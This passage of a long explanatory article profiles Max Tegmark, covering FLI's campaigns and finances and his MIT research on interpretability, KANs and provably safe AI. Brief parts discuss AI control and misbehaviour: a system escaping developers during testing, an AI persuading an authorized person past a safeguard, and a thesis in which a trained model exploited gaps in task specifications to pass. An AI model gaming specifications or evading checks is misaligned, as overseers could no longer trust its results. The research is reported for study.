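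The letter therefore failed to achieve what it requested. It did get people arguing about whether anyone should be building these systems, though the release of GPT-4 two weeks earlier would have started some of that argument anyway. Tegmark spoke at a Senate forum on AI that October, and TIME included him in its 2023 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

Researchers who worry about AI for other reasons also criticized the letter. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher whose work the letter cited, objected that it treated questionable ideas as given and ignored harms already happening. FLI has since taken up some of those harms, while also making its central demand more ambitious. It ran a campaign against deepfakes in 2024 and a 2026 project with the state of Florida on dangerous AI companion apps.

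In October 2025 FLI released the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Unlike the pause, the ban would have no end date, and it would not affect most existing AI. The first 800 or so signatories included Bengio, his fellow pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 other people added their names, but AI companies continued their work. A poll released alongside the statement found that 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should not be developed until it is provably safe and controllable, while 5% wanted it developed as fast as possible.

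The *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 calls for the same ban and adds demands for mandatory safety tests before companies release AI products to consumers and criminal liability for executives responsible for catastrophic harm. It also calls for keeping humans in charge and preventing AI from concentrating power. FLI recruited organizations this time, including the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders, and by September more than a million people had signed, about 30 times as many as signed the pause letter. Signing takes little effort and does not change the law, but politicians notice a coalition that includes both Bannon and the Progressive Democrats of America.

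### An FDA for AI

Tegmark now argues that companies should stop racing to build superintelligence but continue developing AI tools that people can control, for purposes such as diagnosing disease. He also argues that companies should have to prove a powerful system is safe before releasing it.

The last part is what Tegmark means by an "FDA for AI", a phrase he used in September 2026 in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon* (Cirrone, 2026). Before a new drug can be sold in the US, its manufacturer has to show the Food and Drug Administration, with clinical trials, that it is safe and works. AI companies mostly set their own standards. In an FLI statement responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War in February 2026, Tegmark wrote that people's safety and rights should not depend on a company's internal decisions, and that lawmakers should write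 the limits into law.

He had just taken this case to Congress when he spoke to Cirrone. Senator Bernie Sanders had invited senators of both parties to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers" (Curi, 2026). The private session was set for September 16, and the listed speakers were Hinton, Tegmark and the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026). Tegmark said afterward that concern about AI was finally getting through in Washington.

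Some critics think the danger he wants lawmakers to regulate is imaginary. In June 2023, Tegmark and Bengio debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell before an audience in Toronto, arguing that AI poses an existential threat. LeCun, who had signed the Asilomar principles, said that intelligence does not make a machine want to dominate anyone, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with aircraft. Mitchell called the threat speculative and thought that focusing on it distracted people from real harms. About two-thirds of the audience agreed with Tegmark and Bengio before the debate, and slightly fewer did afterward.

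Tegmark uses the ants to answer LeCun's point about domination, arguing that a machine could do great harm while pursuing a different goal. On the charge of speculation, he wrote in 2015 that nobody knows the odds, but that most of the AI researchers in Puerto Rico thought machines would probably match people at every cognitive task within their lifetimes. This was weak evidence, because FLI had chosen the guests. AI Impacts, a project FLI funded in its first round, later surveyed thousands of published AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That estimate is also a guess, but no regulator would approve a drug if its makers guessed that it had a 5% chance of killing everyone.

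Other critics agree that there is a risk but think a halt is unworkable. Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, dismissed the 2025 statement as too vague to turn into policy. A halt would raise the questions of where superintelligence begins and what happens if China builds it while the United States waits.

Tegmark addressed the question about China in a 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*. He argued that neither government wants its own companies to build something nobody can control, because the government would lose power along with everyone else. Each therefore has a selfish reason to restrain its companies, whatever the other does. This is a good argument if both governments believe superintelligence would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it has a strong reason to race, so the argument depends on a claim that LeCun and others reject.

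The comparison with medicines is also imperfect because a drug trial puts a few hundred volunteers at risk, while an AI system capable of escaping its developers might do so during testing, before anyone applies for permission to release it. A rule modeled on the FDA would therefore have to apply earlier, perhaps by requiring a license to train the system, much as nuclear regulators must approve a reactor before construction. It would also need an agreed standard of proof, a problem that Tegmark's research group at MIT works on.

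### Buterin's tokens

FLI can afford these campaigns because Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it a huge quantity of Shiba Inu in 2021. The makers of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, had sent him the tokens unasked. FLI reported contributions of $665.8 million for the year. The size of the gift attracted little notice until Politico published Bordelon's *AI apocalypse* (2024), which reported on it and described FLI as an institute of about two dozen people with a fortune to spend on influencing governments.

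How much cash FLI got is less clear. Nonprofits record a donation at its market value on arrival, but selling that many memecoin tokens would push the price down. CoinDesk (2026) asked FLI about the amount and got no immediate reply, but described the institute as deploying "hundreds of millions of dollars".

Little of this money appears on FLI's own books. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* lists total assets of $6.35 million for 2024. FLI's audited *Financial Statements* for 2025 show that $45.2 million of its $45.4 million in revenue came from the Lightcone Foundation, a related nonprofit with Aguirre on its board. FLI says that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment and that endowment funds covered the gap between its income and spending in 2025. Lightcone therefore probably holds the endowment, though the accounts do not trace Lightcone's money to Buterin.

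The institute's spending rose from about $17 million in 2024 to $46.2 million in 2025. Grants to other organizations made up $26.7 million of the 2025 total. The institute spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, about three times as much as the year before.

FLI accepts no money from governments or AI companies, and its *Finances* names Musk's SpaceXAI among the companies it would turn down. The policy makes FLI more independent than many groups in the field, but its board still has a tie to the industry because Tallinn led the first large investment in Anthropic. Buterin has no say in FLI's decisions. He told the institute several times that he was uneasy about its direction before saying so publicly in March 2026. According to CoinDesk, he felt FLI had moved away from the approach he believed in, although the Pro-Human Declaration had "heartened" him.

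### The Nya Dagbladet grant

In January 2023, *Expo*, a Swedish magazine that investigates the far right, reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation set up by *Nya Dagbladet*, a far-right Swedish online newspaper. FLI had made the offer in a letter of intent. *Expo* called the recipient a "pro-nazi group" in its headline.

Tegmark did not dispute that FLI had made the offer. He said that FLI learned of the newspaper's positions only a few months later, during its standard checks, and immediately revoked the offer. The foundation received no money.

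By Tegmark's account, the checks worked, but FLI had promised the money in a letter before finishing them. *Nya Dagbladet* publishes its views openly and in Swedish, Tegmark's first language, so even a short look at its website should have been enough to stop FLI from sending the letter.

### From president to chair

Tegmark was still FLI's president and Aguirre its executive director in April 2024, when Tegmark briefed members of the House of Representatives on deepfakes. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Our people* listed Tegmark as Founder and Chair and Aguirre as President and CEO. FLI's published history stops in June 2024, so the handover came in the two years after that.

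Aguirre now runs the institute day to day, with a staff of more than 35 whose work ranges from European policy to outreach to churches and trade unions. He and the staff develop the institute's policy positions. Tegmark chairs the five-member board, which checks that those positions fit its mission. He remains FLI's best-known spokesman. TIME put him on its AI list again in August 2026, three weeks before the Senate briefing.

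## AI research at MIT

Tegmark moved his MIT group from cosmology to machine learning in about 2016, two years after he helped found FLI. The date comes from an interview with him on the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022) and fits his publications, which include a theory of deep learning from August 2016. He remains a professor of physics, and MIT describes his main subject as "the physics of intelligence", which uses methods from physics to understand brains and AI.

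The group's stated goal is "intelligible intelligence". In a statement of his research interests for FLI, Tegmark wrote that he would trust a superintelligence to be beneficial only "if I can prove it". Since 2016, the group has mostly worked to make such a proof possible by finding out what neural networks have learned and rewriting it in a form people can check.

Some of this work is part of the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), which the US National Science Foundation has funded since 2020. Its researchers, at MIT and other Boston-area universities, use AI to study physics and physics to study AI. Tegmark helped launch IAIFI and is one of its investigators, but the particle physicist Jesse Thaler became its director. Tegmark also belongs to MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines.

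### Why neural networks can be small

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, and passes each sum through a fixed curve called an activation function. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. A language model is a very large network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text.

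Neural networks with a few million weights can recognize cats in photographs with a million pixels, which is surprising given how many functions are possible. With n yes-or-no inputs there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions, so specifying an arbitrary one takes 2ⁿ bits. For n above 260, that is more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?* (2016), Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick argued that neural networks succeed because the functions people care about are unusually simple. The laws of physics mostly involve simple polynomials, work the same way in different places, and let each thing directly affect only its neighbors. Data from a world with such laws share some of that simplicity, and neural networks happen to be good at representing functions of this kind.

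Multiplication shows how. Take any smooth activation function σ that curves at zero, and combine four neurons:

σ(u+v) + σ(−u−v) − σ(u−v) − σ(v−u)

For small u and v, the constant and linear terms cancel. The squared terms leave a constant multiple of (u+v)² − (u−v)², which equals 4uv, so four neurons can multiply two numbers to any desired accuracy. Multiplying 32 numbers in pairs, then the products in pairs, and so on, takes 31 multiplications and 124 neurons in five stages. Lin and colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 2³² neurons, about four billion, for the same task.

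This explains why a small network can represent a useful function, and why depth helps. The paper set aside the question of how training finds the right weights. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) calls the paper influential but argues that the interesting question is how networks find the functions that work.

### AI Feynman

Symbolic regression is the search for a formula that fits a table of numbers. Trying every formula in order of length could take longer than the age of the universe to reach even a moderately long one, because the number of formulas grows exponentially with length. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) uses the structure of physical formulas to make the problem smaller before searching.

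One of their examples is Newton's law of gravitation. The program gets a table listing the force between two bodies for many values of nine variables: the gravitational constant G, two masses and six coordinates. It then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the units. Both sides of a physical equation must have the same ones, so the program can divide the force by Gm₁²/x₁² and work with ratios such as a = m₂/m₁ and b = x₂/x₁. Six variables remain.
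2. It looks for symmetry. The program trains a neural network on the table, so that it can estimate the force at points the table lacks. Shifting both y coordinates by the same amount leaves the force unchanged, so only their difference, g, matters. The same goes for the z coordinates, with difference h. Four variables remain.
3. It tests whether the formula splits into parts with no variables in common. Here the mass ratio a turns out to be a separate factor.
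4. It solves the parts. One is just a, and the other becomes a simple polynomial when turned upside down.

The answer is a / [(b−1)² + g² + h²], which is Newton's law once the units are back in place.

The third step uses a test for whether f(x, y) is the product of a function of x and a function of y. If it is, then f(x, y) = f(x, c) · f(d, y) / f(d, c) for any fixed c and d, provided f(d, c) isn't zero. Take f = x/y² with x = 6, y = 3, c = 1 and d = 2. The right side is 6 × (2/9) / 2 = 2/3, which equals f(6, 3). For f = x + y, the right side is 7 × 5 / 3, or about 11.7, but f(6, 3) is 9, so x + y can't be factored this way.

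AI Feynman found all 100 equations that Udrescu and Tegmark took from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. Eureqa, the best earlier software they could find, found 71 (they give 68 in their conclusion). They had tuned AI Feynman on those 100 equations, so a fairer test is the 20 harder ones they analyzed only after the settings were final. AI Feynman found 90% of these and Eureqa 15%. The gap was narrower, 67% to 49%, on a collection of rather arbitrary formulas from outside physics, as one would expect if the method works by exploiting physical structure.

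Wiblin and Harris add that the code took an hour to find the elliptical orbit that took Johannes Kepler four years. But the code had an easier task. Kepler had imperfect observations of Mars, made from a moving Earth, and did not know which quantities belonged in the formula. AI Feynman was given up to 100,000 rows of noise-free data calculated from the equation it had to find, with the right variables already in the columns. When random errors of 1% were added to the output values, it recovered only about half of the textbook equations.

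The equations have stayed in use longer than the program. They became part of SRBench, the field's standard benchmark, though *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) reports criticism that drawing the inputs evenly from a fixed range is unlike real physics. They are still not easy to recover. In *Vitrify Exact Learning*, Irwin, Mathiasen and Etminan (2026) recovered 108 of the 120 equations from noise-free data with their company's program, while the best rival program recovered 69. When several variables are noisy, their program mostly returns nothing.

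### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

AI Feynman used a neural network as an intermediate step and then discarded it. In *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the group proposed a type of network that people might be able to read directly. They named it after a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold, who showed that any continuous function of several variables, over a bounded range, can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable.

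An ordinary network has a number on each connection and the same fixed curve at every node. A Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN) has an adjustable curve on each connection, and its nodes only add. With two layers it computes

f(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ( Σᵢ φᵢⱼ(xᵢ) )

where training determines the shape of every φ. Multiplication again makes a good example, because xy = ½(x+y)² − ½(x²+y²). One node adds x and y, and the curve leading out of it squares the sum and halves it. Another node adds x² and y², and the curve leading out of it multiplies by −½. For x = 3 and y = 5, the output is 32 − 17 = 15. Anyone who plotted these curves would see parabolas and straight lines, and could write down the formula.

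Liu and colleagues claimed that Kolmogorov-Arnold networks (KANs) were more accurate and interpretable than ordinary networks on small scientific problems. Their paper prompted many variants, but the comparisons since then are hard to combine. *Kolmogorov Arnold Networks and Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026) reports an average squared error of 15 for a KAN that learned to cube numbers, against 2,600 for an ordinary network that used about 100 times as much computation. That gap has more to do with the ordinary network, which must have been trained badly, since such networks can easily learn to cube numbers. On a classification task in the same study, the KAN scored only slightly higher, at 98.4% against 96.3%.

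Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang were more careful in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024), which gave both types of network the same number of parameters or the same amount of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text and audio. KANs were better at representing formulas, mostly because of their flexible curves, and ordinary networks caught up when given similar curves at the nodes. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* (2026) points out that even equal parameter counts can mislead, because designs of the same size differ in how efficiently they run on real chips.

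Some later versions look promising. *Lookup multivariate Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes one that matched the accuracy of ordinary networks at imitating a randomly generated network, with up to six times less computation. Liu's follow-up, KAN 2.0, added nodes that multiply and tools for finding conservation laws, according to *SW-KAN* (2026). KANs are used in scientific computing, where the functions are smooth and researchers want a formula. They have not replaced ordinary networks in leading language models, the systems Tegmark worries about.

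### Maps and truth inside language models

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a trained network's internal computations produce its outputs. A language model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Tegmark's group looked for familiar quantities in these lists in two studies published in October 2023.

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Wes Gurnee and Tegmark fed the names of tens of thousands of places to Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. They recorded the activations h for each name and fitted a probe, a simple formula w·h + b, to predict latitude and longitude. On places not used in the fitting, the probe for the largest model accounted for about 90% of the variation in position across the world. Similar probes could date historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

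The model therefore contains at least a rough map of the world. When Gurnee and Tegmark fitted the probe without any cities from a particular country, it placed that country's cities much less accurately, which suggests that part of the map came from the probe. The model may partly store facts like "this is in France", which a probe fitted on enough French cities can convert into coordinates.

A good probe also does not show that the model *uses* the map, because activations can carry information that later layers ignore. To test whether the model uses it, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the output changes as the theory predicts.

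In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent whether a statement is true. They gave Llama models simple statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, half of them false. They averaged the models' activations for the true statements and for the false ones, then subtracted the false average from the true one to get a direction in activation space. A probe built from statements on one topic could often separate true from false statements on another, so it wasn't detecting only features specific to the first topic. When Marks and Tegmark added the direction to the activations for a false statement, the model became more likely to label the statement true. Subtracting it from the activations for a true statement had the opposite effect.

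This is much better evidence than a probe alone, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. All the statements were simple and uncontroversial, so the true ones were also widely believed, and a lie detector for AI would have to distinguish truth from common belief.

A more ambitious technique, the sparse autoencoder, is meant to find all of a model's concepts at once, without a researcher choosing them in advance. It is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item will correspond to something a person can name. AI companies had put a lot of work into the method by 2025, when Subhash Kantamneni, Joshua Engels, Tegmark and colleagues tested it in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They compared probes built on the dictionary items with ordinary probes on 113 classification tasks,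 choosing conditions that should have favored the dictionaries, such as scarce or mislabeled data. The autoencoder probes sometimes did better on individual tasks, but adding them to a toolkit of standard methods brought no consistent improvement.

That result makes it less likely that anyone can certify a large model by examining its internal workings. Tegmark's main safety proposal is his attempt to avoid the need to do so.

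### Provable safety

In September 2023 Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published *Provably Safe Systems*, subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". Their approach relies on formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification for every input, not just the ones tested. Engineers have used the technique for decades on a few critical programs, but writing the proofs takes far more work than writing the code.

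Tegmark and Omohundro want a powerful AI system to write both a program and a proof that it meets a specification written by a person. The person then runs a proof checker. Nobody has to trust the AI or understand its work, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. Tegmark (2023) said in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given that December, that a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 350 lines of Python. The plan also includes chips built to run only programs that carry a valid proof.

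When an AI can do something useful but can't write it down as a program, Tegmark proposes training a network on the task and then having another system extract what the network has learned. In a small example he described in the talk, the group trained a network to add binary numbers, automatically turned its internal workings into Python, and proved in the verification language Dafny that the result adds any two numbers correctly, including ones far outside the training data. In 2024, the group's method succeeded on 32 of 62 simple algorithmic tasks.

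In a second talk, *Provably Safe AI* (2025), Tegmark conjectured that the share of a network's knowledge that can be extracted will grow with its intelligence. He said that cats can't code, while people can write down some of what they know. But people still can't write down how they recognize a face, and a short program for adding binary numbers was already known. The conjecture needs evidence from abilities for which nobody has such a program.

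### Vericoding

Vericoding means having AI write a program and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification, whereas "vibe coding" starts from a description in plain English. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), with Tegmark as last author, provides 12,504 formal specifications for testing how well AI does at vericoding.

One of the tasks is to add two binary numbers given as lists of digits, lowest digit first. The specification requires the output to contain only zeros and ones and to equal the sum of the two inputs. For 3 and 1, written [1,1] and [1], a correct program returns [0,0,1], which is 4. If the specification left out the second condition, a program that always returned [0] would pass with a valid proof.

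Nine ready-made language models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for the programming language Rust) and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any of the models solved it. The best single models reached 68%, 31% and 18%. On DafnyBench, an older test where the program already exists and the AI supplies only the missing proof steps, one model scored 68% in 2024 and the best single model scored 89% in 2025, a large gain in about a year. The often-quoted rise from 68% to 96% overstates the gain because the 96% combines the results of several models.

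Dafny and Verus rely on a large automated solver that the user has to trust, rather than producing a proof that the user can check with 350 lines of Python. Lean is closer to what Tegmark has in mind, but the models did worst with it.

Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successes by hand. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had specifications that an AI had translated poorly from another language. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a master's thesis that Tegmark supervised, Tan (2026) trained an open-source model by rewarding it for passing such tasks. Its success rate in Dafny rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the model had learned to exploit gaps in the specifications. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model respond to error messages, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to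 31.1%. In Lean, breaking proofs into smaller pieces raised the success rate on a small pilot set from 46% to 69% without further training. Results were still weak on code from a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses.

These models were modest, and frontier AI has advanced much faster. Tegmark predicted in December 2023 that AI would revolutionize formal verification, and for mathematics he was right. Tan reports that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 with computer-checked proofs. In 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, reached gold-medal standard. Aristotle also used Lean to prove open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that people had failed to solve for decades. Lean checks every step of such a proof, so, as Tegmark argues, people can trust the result without trusting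 the AI that found it.

However, a well-known mathematical problem already has a specification, because mathematicians agree on what the problem is. Nobody has a comparable specification of what it means for an AI system to be safe. Tan notes that a team of experts once needed a month just to state one modern theorem in Lean.

### Can anyone specify harm?

The main objection to the program is that a proof applies to a mathematical model, while harm happens in the physical world, as Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). To prove that a new molecule will hurt nobody, one would need an accurate model of the human body and a good deal of data about particular bodies. Biology has no such model, and a valid proof based on a poor one would not show that the molecule is safe.

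In his 2023 talk, Tegmark wanted harm to be "impossible according to the laws of physics", since even a superintelligence can't break those. By the end of the talk, he was asking for "quantitative safety bounds at least", like the known rates of side effects for a drug. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which he and Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others, develops this weaker version. The approach requires a model of the world that includes its own uncertainty, a specification of acceptable effects, and a proof that the probability of breaking the specification stays below some limit.

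Proponents also reply that provable safety doesn't require modeling everything. A DNA synthesizer could reject any order without valid authorization, and engineers would need to prove only that its controls cannot be bypassed. That seems achievable, and so does much safer software, which would matter a great deal if AI systems become expert hackers. But securing dangerous machines one by one protects only against dangers somebody has thought of, and it would not stop an AI system from persuading an authorized person to place the order. The narrow version of provable safety is a sound engineering program, but nobody has shown that it is the only path to controllable AGI.

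### The Beneficial AI Foundation and Verity

Much of the verification work now takes place outside MIT, at the Beneficial AI Foundation. The vericoding benchmark had 13 authors, eight from the foundation and five from MIT, including Tegmark. His group and the foundation are building open-source verification tools, including software that lets many people work on one large proof. They are also trying to verify Signal, which Tegmark said in 2025 would be the first formally verified messaging app.

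His other machine learning project is about news. During the pandemic, he looked for ways to use machine learning to counter the distortions he saw in the media, and in October 2020 he and Meia Chita-Tegmark, also a co-founder of FLI, set up the Improve the News Foundation. He and the MIT student Samantha D'Alonzo analyzed about a million articles from roughly 100 newspapers, using only how often each newspaper used particular phrases. The newspapers differed along two main axes. One ran from left to right and agreed well with human ratings, and the other ran from critical to supportive of the establishment.

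The foundation uses its website and podcast to gather reports of the same event from different outlets and try to separate the facts from the spin. It renamed the product Verity in 2023. Wiblin had some reservations when he discussed the project with Tegmark in 2022 and asked whether people want anything from the news except confirmation of their biases.
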